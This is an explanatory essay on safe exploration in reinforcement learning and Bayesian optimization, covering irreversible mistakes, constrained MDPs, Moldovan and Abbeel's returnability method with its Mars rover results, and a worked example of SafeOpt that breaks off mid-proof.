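# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization when a mistake cannot be undone

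## What safe exploration is, and why it needs prior knowledge

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error while avoiding trials that do harm, such as hurting a patient, wrecking a robot or cutting the power to a city. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to collect as much reward as possible, on average, in problems where it matters to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition includes systems that only need to be safe once deployed, such as a robot that learns to walk in simulation, where its falls do no damage. Safe exploration concerns systems that learn in the real world and therefore need to be safe while they learn.

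In the theory of safe exploration, a catastrophe is an error after which no later action can restore what was lost. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well the next day. When errors are ordinary, a learner that takes too long a step can take a shorter one next time. When one bad trial is final, the learner has to get the step length right beforehand, so it becomes important to ask how much it must already know for any step to be safe.

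### An agent and an optimizer

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, a reward and a probability of arriving in each next state. For a delivery robot in an office building, the state is its position, the actions are moves, and it earns a reward for each parcel it delivers. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state; for example, the robot might go left at the lift nine times in ten. Exploration means taking actions whose results the agent does not yet know, such as turning into a new corridor that may be a short cut or may end in a staircase the robot could fall down.

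Bayesian optimization has no states. The optimizer picks an input x, observes a noisy value of an unknown function f at x, and picks again. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) adds the requirement that f(x) stay at or above a threshold h in every trial while the optimizer searches for the best input. One application in the paper is choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted along the spines of injured patients. In this setting the harm occurs in the trial itself, whereas in an MDP it can come later, because a move that looks harmless may lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable.

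To choose its next trial, the optimizer has to predict the outcomes of inputs it has not tested. A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every point, assuming that similar inputs have similar values. In a simplified version of the spinal example, the only input is the current and the only outcome is a comfort score out of ten. After several tests at 2 milliamps, the GP might estimate a comfort of 8 there with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a comfort of 6 at an untested 6 milliamps with an uncertainty of 1.5. Confidence bounds are set some multiple of σ above and below the estimate, so that the true value lies between them with a stated probability. With a multiple of two, the bounds on comfort at 6 milliamps are 3 and 9.

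A Lipschitz constant L is cruder and stronger knowledge. It is an upper bound on how much f can change per unit of distance. Suppose that comfort must not fall below 5 and changes by at most 1.5 points per milliamp. A setting with comfort 8 has a margin of 3 points, so every setting within 3/1.5 = 2 milliamps of it is known to be safe without testing. In general, the safe step is (f(x) − h)/L, where h is the safety threshold. When measurements are noisy, a lower confidence bound must replace f(x). If the true constant is 3, the safe step is half as long, and an optimizer that relied on 1.5 could reduce the patient's comfort to 2.

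### Why standard learners can afford mistakes

Regret measures what a learner loses by having to learn. It is the reward that some standard, usually the best policy, would have collected over T steps, minus the reward the learner collected. If the best corridor gives a reward of 1 per step and the robot spends 100 of its first 10,000 steps in one that gives none, its regret is 100, or 0.01 per step. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step falls to zero.

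A regret of √T meets that target, but over a million steps it leaves room for a thousand steps of complete failure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that such a goal assumes catastrophe is impossible. If the same numbers are risks of death, the average risk of one in a thousand per step looks small, but the chance of surviving a million such steps is practically zero.

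Bounded rewards help make the usual target sensible, since with rewards between 0 and 1 the agent can lose at most 1 on any single step. They do not suffice, because an agent might fall into a state where it receives 0 forever. Learning theory avoids this problem in several ways. In the simplest online models, actions have no lasting effect, and the learner faces the same sequence of situations as the standard it is compared with. Other work resets the agent to a starting state at the beginning of each episode, so that the damage ends with the episode. Without resets, theorists usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that conventional algorithms depend on this assumption and that it fails in many applications, since an agent often cannot recover by itself after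 a catastrophic action.

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) use the diameter of an MDP to measure how recoverable mistakes are. The diameter D is the smallest number such that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. In an MDP with S states and A actions, their algorithm has regret of order D·S·√(A·T) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. If a robot needs 50 steps to climb back out of the basement, D is at least 50. If it can fall down the stairs and break permanently, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

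Optimism is an excellent strategy when mistakes are recoverable. An optimistic learner assumes that each action has the highest value the data still allow, then takes the action with the highest assumed value. Suppose it has tried action A often enough to know that its value is between 0.68 and 0.72, and has never tried B. B's value could be as high as 1, so the learner picks B. If B disappoints, its upper bound falls and little is lost. But every untried action starts with the highest upper bound, so the learner eventually tries them all. GP-UCB, an optimizer that always tests the input with the highest upper confidence bound, behaves the same way. In the dial example, it would choose 6 milliamps, where the bound is 9 but comfort might be 3, over 2 milliamps, where the bound is 8.2. Sui and colleagues found that GP-UCB did not stay safe in their experiments, and no theorem guarantees that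 it will.

Exploration methods that don't rely on optimism have the same difficulty. Many simpler methods pick a random action every so often, and García and Fernández call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". Keeping regret low whatever the true rewards are also requires taking inferior actions repeatedly. *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* sets out a lower bound for bandit problems (repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards and no states). Over T rounds, an algorithm that meets this requirement must take each inferior action at least on the order of log(T)/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between that action's average reward and the best one. The requirement excludes a learner that always takes action 1, for instance, because it has no regret if action 1 is best but regret proportional to T otherwise. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the formula gives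 about 1,400 trials of each inferior action, up to a constant factor.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

When a mistake cannot be undone, trying everything can be fatal, but holding back does not solve the problem either. Marcus Hutter gives a short proof in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). An agent chooses 0 or 1 in the first step. In one possible world, 0 leads to heaven, where the reward is always 1, and 1 leads to hell, where the reward is always 0. In the other world, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that knows which world it is in collects T over T steps. If it does not know, either choice earns nothing in one of the two worlds. Tossing a coin gives an expected reward of T/2 in both worlds, so the regret is still T/2, however large T is.

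*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and illustrates it with an MDP that has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't safely try either action, since it may lead to permanent low reward, but if it avoids both it may miss the high reward. A better algorithm or more computing power would not help, because the agent can only find out which action is which by taking one, and it can't undo that choice.

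Hutter suggests another way to score the learner: compare it at each step with the best action available from its current state, so that the fatal choice counts as one error instead of T lost rewards. He argues that nobody deserves much blame for a single wrong decision made without the necessary information. Plaut and colleagues reply that, by this measure, an agent in hell performs optimally for the rest of time, since all actions there are equally good. Both points seem right. Hutter's measure is a fair way to grade a learner, but it doesn't reflect the harm to the patient on whom the learner made its one mistake.

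### What a learner can have in advance

Every guarantee of safe and successful exploration therefore assumes something that rules out the Heaven or Hell problem, and there are fairly few candidates for that assumption. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) likewise write in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees in their field can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

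The most common kind of prior knowledge is a known safe start. If we add a third action to the Heaven or Hell problem, one that the agent knows is harmless and gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent can stay out of hell. But it still can't look for heaven without risking hell, and if it keeps to the safe action, its regret against the best action grows as T/2. A safe start therefore lets the agent stay safe, but the agent learns nothing about the untried actions unless something connects them to the safe one.

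Smoothness makes that connection by letting a test of one input count as evidence about similar inputs. Sui and colleagues call their problem "clearly a hopeless task" without assumptions, and they need two. The first is a seed set of inputs known to be safe, without which the optimizer would have no known safe place to start. The second is a limit on how abruptly f can vary, without which it could never leave the seed set. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, tests only points that it can certify as safe from these two assumptions. Heaven and hell, by contrast, lie one action apart, and no measure of similarity lets experience with one action count as evidence about another.

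Even a partial model of a system can replace trials with calculation. Brunke and colleagues split a robot's dynamics into a nominal part, which engineers know, and an unknown part, which the robot has to learn. Classical robust control assumes that the unknown part stays within stated limits and finds a controller that works for everything inside them. The guarantee holds only within those limits, so it doesn't cover a gust of wind stronger than the engineers allowed for.

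Sometimes it is enough to know that losses are bounded. For example, a company loses a little goodwill when a viewer dislikes a film it recommended. If the company knows the most it can lose on each bad recommendation, it can set aside a budget for experiments. This assumption holds only where no single trial can be a catastrophe, so it suits commerce better than surgery.

The remaining source of knowledge is a teacher or mentor. García and Fernández describe learners that start from a teacher's examples, derive a whole policy from demonstrations, or take advice as they go. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, which helped it avoid many crashes. Recent guarantees for irreversible environments rely on a mentor whom the agent can ask what to do while it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell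 note that the agent also needs some way to tell when to ask. Their own work again uses a form of smoothness for this, assuming that what the mentor did in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

### Three senses of "safe"

The literature uses the word "safe" for quite different guarantees that a learner must provide. Wachi and colleagues list seven common ways to write a safety constraint, which for most purposes can be grouped into three.

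One way to define safety is to give each action a cost as well as a reward and require that the expected total cost of an episode not exceed a limit d, written E[Σ c(s,a)] ≤ d. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as the most common form of safety constraint. It is convenient because cost can be treated mathematically like reward, but it permits bad episodes as long as milder ones balance them. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which the action "left" brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and "right" ends the episode. A policy that goes left exactly five times and then right always does 5 units of damage. A policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, and otherwise right, has the same average damage and reward, but about one episode in three exceeds 5 units of damage, and more than one in eight exceeds 10.

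A stricter guarantee is that the agent will, with high probability, be safe in every episode. For a single episode, this means that it stays inside the safe region from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a strict enough limit on expected cost can imply this guarantee but is not equivalent to it. The chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so keeping that number below 0.01 also keeps the chance below 0.01. But a low chance of failure does not ensure a low expected number of unsafe steps. An agent that gets stuck in an unsafe state for a thousand steps in one episode out of a thousand, and is otherwise safe, has a 0.001 chance of failure per episode but an expected count of one unsafe step.

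Where failure is final and ends the episode, the two measures nearly coincide, since a cost of 1 on failure makes the expected cost equal to the chance of failure. A 1 percent chance of a fatal error in each of 100 independent episodes gives a 63 percent chance of at least one. A guarantee for exploration therefore has to cover the whole run of learning, and many do not. Mestres and colleagues observe that several well-known methods for expected-cost constraints generally fail to guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. Their own guarantee covers K successive policy updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure for each update, so keeping the same overall probability over a longer run requires a smaller δ and more data per update. Some results guarantee that every policy the agent uses while learning respects a limit on *expected* cost,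 which still allows a failure in a single episode.

The strictest safety guarantee is a hard constraint, which keeps the cost within its limit at every step with probability 1. Torque limits on a robot arm and maximum doses of a drug are typical cases, because exceeding them once can do permanent damage. Noisy trials alone cannot establish this guarantee, since repeating a measurement narrows the confidence bounds around f(x) but never closes them. The remaining certainty has to come from what the designers knew beforehand. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases such as collisions and voltage limits, where a single violation is catastrophic, and notes that they require accurate models and a good deal of caution. Softer constraints suit simulation, or lapses such as briefly going too fast.

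*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2022) reports that most work on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint, and that the main appeal of such methods is that they need no explicit model. The agent learns what is dangerous from experience, so it must be free to try dangerous actions.

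## Constraints on expected cost and the ability to return, 1999 to 2012

Most soft-constraint methods build on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose standard theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A CMDP adds a limit on expected total cost to an ordinary MDP, so the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[Σ r(s,a)] subject to E[Σ c(s,a)] ≤ d,

where r is the reward, c the cost and d the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. The basic theory takes the transition probabilities as known, so it is a theory of planning. Learners use it with estimates in place of the true probabilities, and they inherit whatever an expected-cost limit fails to rule out.

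### Solving a CMDP

Suppose a delivery robot can reach the other wing of a building either across a stair landing or by the lift. Crossing the landing earns 10 points per trip on average, but the robot falls down the stairs in 2 percent of crossings. The lift earns 6 points and is safe. Each fall has a cost of 1, and the owner allows an expected cost of 0.01 per trip. Always crossing would exceed that limit, so without randomness the robot has to take the lift every time. If it instead tosses a coin before each trip and crosses on heads, its expected cost is exactly 0.01 and it earns 8 points on average. An ordinary MDP never requires randomness, because it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

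Planners often solve an ordinary MDP backwards, choosing the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that this method no longer works once the best policy may have to randomize. A more basic difficulty is that how much risk the agent can take in one state depends on how much it takes in all the others, so the planner has to decide what to do in every state at once.

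Occupancy measures make this possible. The occupancy measure x(s,a) is the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the planner can search for the best x instead of the best policy:

maximize Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a)

subject to Σ x(s,a)·c(s,a) ≤ d,

Σₐ x(s,a) = ρ(s) + Σ P(s | s′,a′)·x(s′,a′) for every state s, and x ≥ 0.

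Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′ that can lead to s. The equation requires the agent to act in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. Without it, the solution could put the robot next to the most valuable parcel a thousand times per episode with no route leading there. The objective and constraints are all linear in x, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. To get the policy, divide x for each action by the total x for all actions in that state. If x is 0.3 for crossing the landing and 0.1 for turning back from it, the robot should cross on three quarters of its visits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay that works through Altman's main results, proves that any policy, even one that remembers its whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some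 policy that looks only at the current state, so nothing is lost by considering only policies of the second kind.

The linear program also shows why an optimal policy needs little randomness. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective has an optimum at a corner. A cost limit slices the solid with a plane, and each new corner lies on an edge between two old ones, so the best policy under one limit mixes at most two deterministic policies. More generally, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound for long-run averages by counting only the independent limits that bind. Its optimal policy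 randomly picks one deterministic policy at the start and follows it from then on.

Engineers may still dislike a car or a website that chooses its actions partly at random, because those actions are hard to explain. But the best deterministic policy can earn far less reward than the best randomized one. The 2020 essay shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

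### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian form of the problem replaces the limit with a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ r(s,a)] − λ·(E[Σ c(s,a)] − d).

With a penalty of λ = 200 points per fall, crossing the landing is worth 10 − 200 × 0.02 = 6 points, the same as the lift. Adding back λ·d = 200 × 0.01 = 2 gives 8, which is what the best constrained policy earns. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, the two linear programs in this correspondence have equal values.

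Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward and training an ordinary learner on the result doesn't guarantee the correct policy, even when the penalty is set correctly. The 2020 essay explains why. With any penalty below 200 the robot always crosses, and with any penalty above 200 it never does. A penalty of exactly 200 yields the correct value, but every mixture of crossing and not crossing then scores equally well, including always crossing, which has twice the permitted cost.

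Many learners therefore adjust the penalty on cost during learning, raising it when cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when cost is below the limit. In the essay's simulation, which has one state and two actions, the policy settles on the best mixture of actions when the penalty changes quickly and the policy slowly. When the penalty is the slower of the two, the policy swings back and forth between its two extremes. According to the essay, nearly all the CMDP learning papers that update at two speeds use the slower penalty. The delivery robot would then always cross for long periods and never cross for others. Its average cost may meet the limit, but it falls during the periods when it always crosses. Only more recent algorithms stay within the limit in every episode of learning.

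### When the cost is a catastrophe

If the robot's policy has an expected cost at the limit of 0.01, it satisfies the constraint even in an episode where the robot falls, because the constraint applies only to the expectation. Over 500 independent trips, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent. The expected five falls may be acceptable if the owner can repair the robot. But if each episode is an operation on a patient and a cost of 1 is a death, the same constraint permits 500 operations in which at least one patient will almost certainly die.

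The 99.3 percent figure depends on when the coin is tossed, which the constraint does not specify. Suppose the owner tosses it only once, before the first trip, and the robot then crosses on all 500 trips or on none. The expected number of falls is still five, but the chance of at least one fall drops to about 50 percent, because the robot avoids the stairs entirely on tails and is almost sure to fall on heads. Under a CMDP with a limit on average cost, the two schemes are equally good. For an owner whose robot cannot be replaced, they are very different, and neither is acceptable.

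An expected-cost limit also lets safe branches of an episode offset dangerous ones. Suppose the robot reaches the landing on half of its trips and a corridor without stairs, where it is in no danger, on the other half. If it always crosses the landing, its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which meets the limit. But once it is at the landing, it faces a risk of 0.02, twice what the limit would allow for a trip that began there. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can conflict in this way with Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Constraints that apply to each individual run don't have this problem.

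Keeping the chance of any catastrophe in 500 episodes down to 1 percent requires lowering the limit to about 0.00002 per episode. A planner that knows the transition probabilities can enforce this limit, but a learner must first estimate them. From trials alone, it would take about 150,000 episodes without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is this low.

Another remedy is to count an agent's whole working life as one episode. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less one per time step. A ten-step route leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1 percent of trips. A twenty-step route avoids the crowd. The short route averages about 89 points per trip and the long one 80, but a robot that keeps taking the short route is almost sure to be destroyed eventually.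 Baumann and colleagues conclude that expected value is a poor objective when what matters is how a single agent fares over time. Much of the problem in this example, though, comes from scoring each trip as if a new robot made it. If destruction ends all future rewards, the long route has the higher expected total over 23 trips or more. A longer horizon therefore solves much of the problem, provided that someone knows the robot can be destroyed and how likely that is on each route.

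### Safety as the ability to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns ergodicity, the usual assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, into a constraint. If the environment doesn't guarantee a way back, the agent should only go where it is likely to still be able to return. This method doesn't require a list of catastrophes.

Since the agent does not know the dynamics, it works with a belief β, a probability distribution over the possible transition rules. It sets out from a home state s₀ with an outbound policy. At a random moment someone recalls it, and from wherever it then stands it follows a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

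P(the agent gets back to s₀) ≥ δ,

where the probability averages over the possible worlds in β, the time of the recall and the chance events on the way. Here δ is the required chance of success, so values near 1 are strict. For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume a fixed chance 1 − γ of recall at each step, which gives the agent about 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99. For a helicopter learning to fly, a policy with δ = 0.98 means that whenever the experiment ends, the machine can land safely with probability 98 percent.

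Moldovan and Abbeel show that simpler definitions fail. A list of safe states is not enough, because one policy may pass through a state at little risk while another stays there and repeats a risky action until it fails. It is also not enough for every possible world to contain a way back. If a robot climbs down into a cave with two tunnels and only one leads out, a return route certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which tunnel to take. This is the Heaven or Hell problem applied to the return trip. The definition avoids it by requiring one return policy that works across the possible worlds.

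Averaging the possible worlds into a single model would make the problem an ordinary MDP, but it can overstate the chance of returning. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to open the door has a 50 percent chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get through eventually. In reality, retrying a locked door doesn't help, and the chance of getting home is only 50 percent.

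Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by translating 3SAT, a logic problem, into a navigation problem. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to be true. In the translation, each clause becomes a set of three gates, and a gate opens only if its condition is true. The agent can get home in some possible world exactly when the formula has a solution. The proof relies on the same unknown variable controlling gates in different places. A designer can't simply exclude such connections, because they also let an agent learn about a place before going there.

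### A cautious version that computers can solve

To get around the hardness, Moldovan and Abbeel use the averaged model after all, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If p is the average of the possible transition rules P, the penalty for action a in state s is

σ(s,a) = Σ E_β[min(0, P(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a))],

summed over the next states s′. It is zero when the agent knows what an action does, and becomes more negative as the possible worlds disagree. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the penalized value never exceeds the true one, as long as the total reward in every possible world lies between 0 and 1. A probability of getting home always does.

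For a move that either always works or always leaves the robot where it is, the penalty is −2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that it works. If the robot needs one such move to get home and q = 0.8, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.32. In the averaged model the robot needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4. The method therefore estimates a 60 percent chance of getting home when the true chance is 80 percent. This doubles the estimated risk of failure, which errs on the side of safety but can rule out good policies.

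The calculation then has two steps. The first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy and, for every state, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there. The second solves a CMDP to find the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the expected value of that bound, minus the penalties for uncertain outbound moves, at or above δ. This second step uses Altman's linear program, with a computed chance of return in place of a cost supplied by the designer. Its solutions are usually randomized policies, which sometimes produced aimless random walks in the experiments, so Moldovan and Abbeel had the agent take the safest of the proposed actions.

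### Cliffs and craters

The first experiments use a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The robot can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares when it reaches a new one. Moldovan and Abbeel compare their method with a version of R-max, an optimistic algorithm that adds a bonus for actions whose results are still uncertain. In the example shown, R-max drops into a pit and gets stuck, while their method uncovers the whole map. In another grid, their method avoids a descent at first, then makes it after seeing enough of the surroundings to find a way back up.

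One grid reproduces the 80 percent case above. The robot's way back depends on an unseen square, which blocks the path at one of its five possible heights. The method forbids the move at δ = 1 and permits it only at δ = 0.6 or below. On randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the share of squares that the robot explored, because a robot that falls into a pit cannot explore any further.

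The larger test simulates a rover on a real 2-kilometre by 1-kilometre area of Mars, using height data from orbit. The model divides the ground into 20-metre squares and lets the rover descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it can easily enter craters that are hard to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measure success by how much the rover reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain, in 15,000 steps.

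| Setting | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| Safe exploration, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| Safe exploration, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as the rover did under even the strictest of these settings. A rover that applied δ = 0.98 to the averaged model, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained one. At δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all, because the height data had some error in it and a return could therefore never be completely certain.

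These results are good evidence that ignoring the ability to return is a poor strategy even when the only goal is to gather information. They are weaker evidence about how often the method fails, because they come from a single stretch of terrain. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as its new home, so δ applies to each plan separately and not to the whole journey. A rover that took a 2 percent risk of no return 35 times in succession would have about an even chance of being stranded. The true figure should be lower because the penalty exaggerates the risk, but the guarantee does not limit the total risk over the journey.

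### Two kinds of prior knowledge

A limit on expected cost protects only against the harms included in the cost. Geibel and Wysotzki, for instance, defined risk as the probability of reaching a set of undesirable states, and Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) object in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that this set has to be known in advance. Requiring the ability to return can protect a robot from a trap that nobody listed, but only if the robot's belief about the dynamics covers the trap. The Mars model describes slopes, so a rover using it would treat a flat patch of soft sand as perfectly safe.

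Returnability also forbids one-way moves that do no harm. In an earlier workshop version, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent can reach its objective and then return to the start, and they expect this to hold in most interesting problems. It holds for a robot that maps a building but not for one that pours concrete, and a strict return requirement would have ruled out sending rovers to Mars. Returnability also permits some harmful actions, since a robot can knock someone over and still drive back to its charging station.

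Both problems depend on what the designers include in the state. If the state records the injured person's condition, the robot can't return to its starting state after a collision, so the criterion forbids the collision. But if the state also records how much fuel remains, the criterion forbids driving. Designers therefore have to judge which changes matter when they describe states, just as they do when they name costs in a CMDP. Returnability still reduces the work, because a designer can say that position matters without listing every place where a robot might get stuck. The two approaches also combine well, because the 2012 method accepts several constraints at once. A designer could use a cost limit for known, repairable harms and returnability for unknown traps.

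Later work still required the agent to be able to return, but changed what it was assumed to know. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) replaces the belief with Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, assuming that similar actions in similar states lead to similar places. The agent takes an action only if every outcome consistent with its past observations leaves it a sure way back to a known safe set. If the constants are large enough, this guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic. Constants that are larger than necessary slow exploration but do not make it unsafe. Turchetta and colleagues also require a way back, but avoid solving a large linear program at every step.

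## SafeOpt: trying only points certified safe, 2015

When an optimizer's choices don't change any state, it doesn't have to plan a return to safety, and it can certify a trial by predicting that trial's result alone. Sui and colleagues deliberately chose this simpler problem. They note that Moldovan and Abbeel's method covers more situations, but that in that more general setting a safe policy may not exist, the algorithms are far more complex, and convergence isn't guaranteed. SafeOpt guarantees both safety and convergence.

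SafeOpt works on a finite set D of candidate inputs, such as the settings of a dial. It starts with the safety threshold h, a seed set S₀ of known safe inputs, a Lipschitz constant L for f, and a GP model.

### From measurements to confidence intervals

A GP needs a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the assumed covariance between the values of f at two inputs. The widely used squared exponential kernel is exp(−s²/2l²), where s is the distance between the inputs and l is the length scale. It equals 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows beyond l. After some measurements y, the estimate and uncertainty at any input x are

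μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ₀²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ₀²I)⁻¹k(x).

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measurements, the vector k(x) contains those between x and each measurement, and σ₀² is the variance of the noise. A test reduces uncertainty mainly at nearby inputs. For example, if σ is 1 everywhere before testing and the noise variance is 0.01, a single test reduces σ to 0.1 at the tested input, to 0.48 half a length scale away and to 0.80 a full length scale away.

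In round t, the confidence interval at x runs from μ(x) − β_t·σ(x) to μ(x) + β_t·σ(x), where the multiplier β_t determines how cautious the optimizer is. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with all earlier intervals for the same input, so intervals can shrink but never grow. The resulting interval has lower end ℓ_t(x), upper end u_t(x), and width w_t(x) = u_t(x) − ℓ_t(x). The lower end starts at h for seed inputs, because they are known to be safe.

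### Choosing the next test

SafeOpt begins each round by updating the safe set:

S_t = {x′ ∈ D : ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h for some x ∈ S_{t−1}},

where d(x,x′) is the distance between two inputs. In words, x′ is safe if it lies within the safe step, (ℓ_t(x) − h)/L, of some input x in the previous safe set.

The optimizer could now simply test whichever safe input it is most uncertain about. But as Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out, this wastes tests on learning the whole function, including parts that don't matter. SafeOpt considers only two kinds of safe input. Expanders are those that might make the safe set larger:

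G_t = {x ∈ S_t : u_t(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h for some x′ ∈ D outside S_t}.

If the value of an expander turned out to be as high as the data allow, at least one more input would become safe to try. Maximizers are inputs that might be the best in the safe set:

M_t = {x ∈ S_t : u_t(x) ≥ the highest ℓ_t in S_t}.

SafeOpt then tests the expander or maximizer with the widest interval. It uses pessimistic estimates to decide which inputs are safe and optimistic estimates to decide which safe inputs are worth testing.

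### One round with five settings

Suppose a clinic can set a stimulator to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 milliamps. As before, comfort must not fall below 5 and changes by at most 1.5 points per milliamp. SafeOpt has already certified 1, 2 and 3 milliamps, and this round's bounds on comfort are as follows.

| Current | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Safe | Expander | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
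| 1 mA | 6.2 | 7.0 | 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| 2 mA | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.6 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 mA | 6.6 | 7.8 | 1.2 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 mA | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 | yes (new) | yes | no |
| 5 mA | 3.8 | 8.5 | 4.7 | no | no | no |

Comfort at 3 milliamps is at least 6.6, so at 4 milliamps it is at least 6.6 − 1.5 = 5.1, which is safe. The GP alone would not have certified this setting, since its lower bound there is 4.2. Nothing certifies 5 milliamps yet. It is two steps from 3 milliamps, so comfort there is only guaranteed to be at least 3.6.

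The only expander is 4 milliamps, because a comfort of 7.0 there would guarantee at least 5.5 at 5 milliamps. The highest possible value at 3 milliamps would guarantee only 7.8 − 3 = 4.8 at 5 milliamps. The maximizers are 2 and 3 milliamps, because the best guaranteed comfort is 7.4 and no other safe setting has an upper bound that high. Testing 1 milliamp would be safe but would not help, because it is neither an expander nor a maximizer. Of the three useful settings, 4 milliamps has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tests it next.

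GP-UCB would test 5 milliamps, where the upper bound is highest. Sui and colleagues also consider Safe-UCB, a simple compromise that tests the certified input with the highest upper bound, here 2 milliamps. Safe-UCB would not test 4 milliamps, because 4 cannot be better than 2, so it would never establish whether 5 milliamps is safe, even though 5 might be the best setting.

If further tests at 4 milliamps raise the lower bound there to 6.5, then 5 milliamps becomes safe to try. If they instead reduce the upper bound to 6.2, the best possible guarantee for 5 milliamps is 4.7. In that case 4 milliamps stops being an expander, and SafeOpt never tries 5 milliamps, even if the true comfort there is 6.

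According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, SafeOpt typically begins by exploring mostly the edge of the safe set, where the intervals are widest. Once measurements come closer to the safety limit, it alternates between expanding the set and looking for the best input inside it.

### The theorem

The proof of safety is short. Suppose that every confidence interval contains the true value of f. Then whenever SafeOpt certifies an input x′ on the basis of x,

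f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h.

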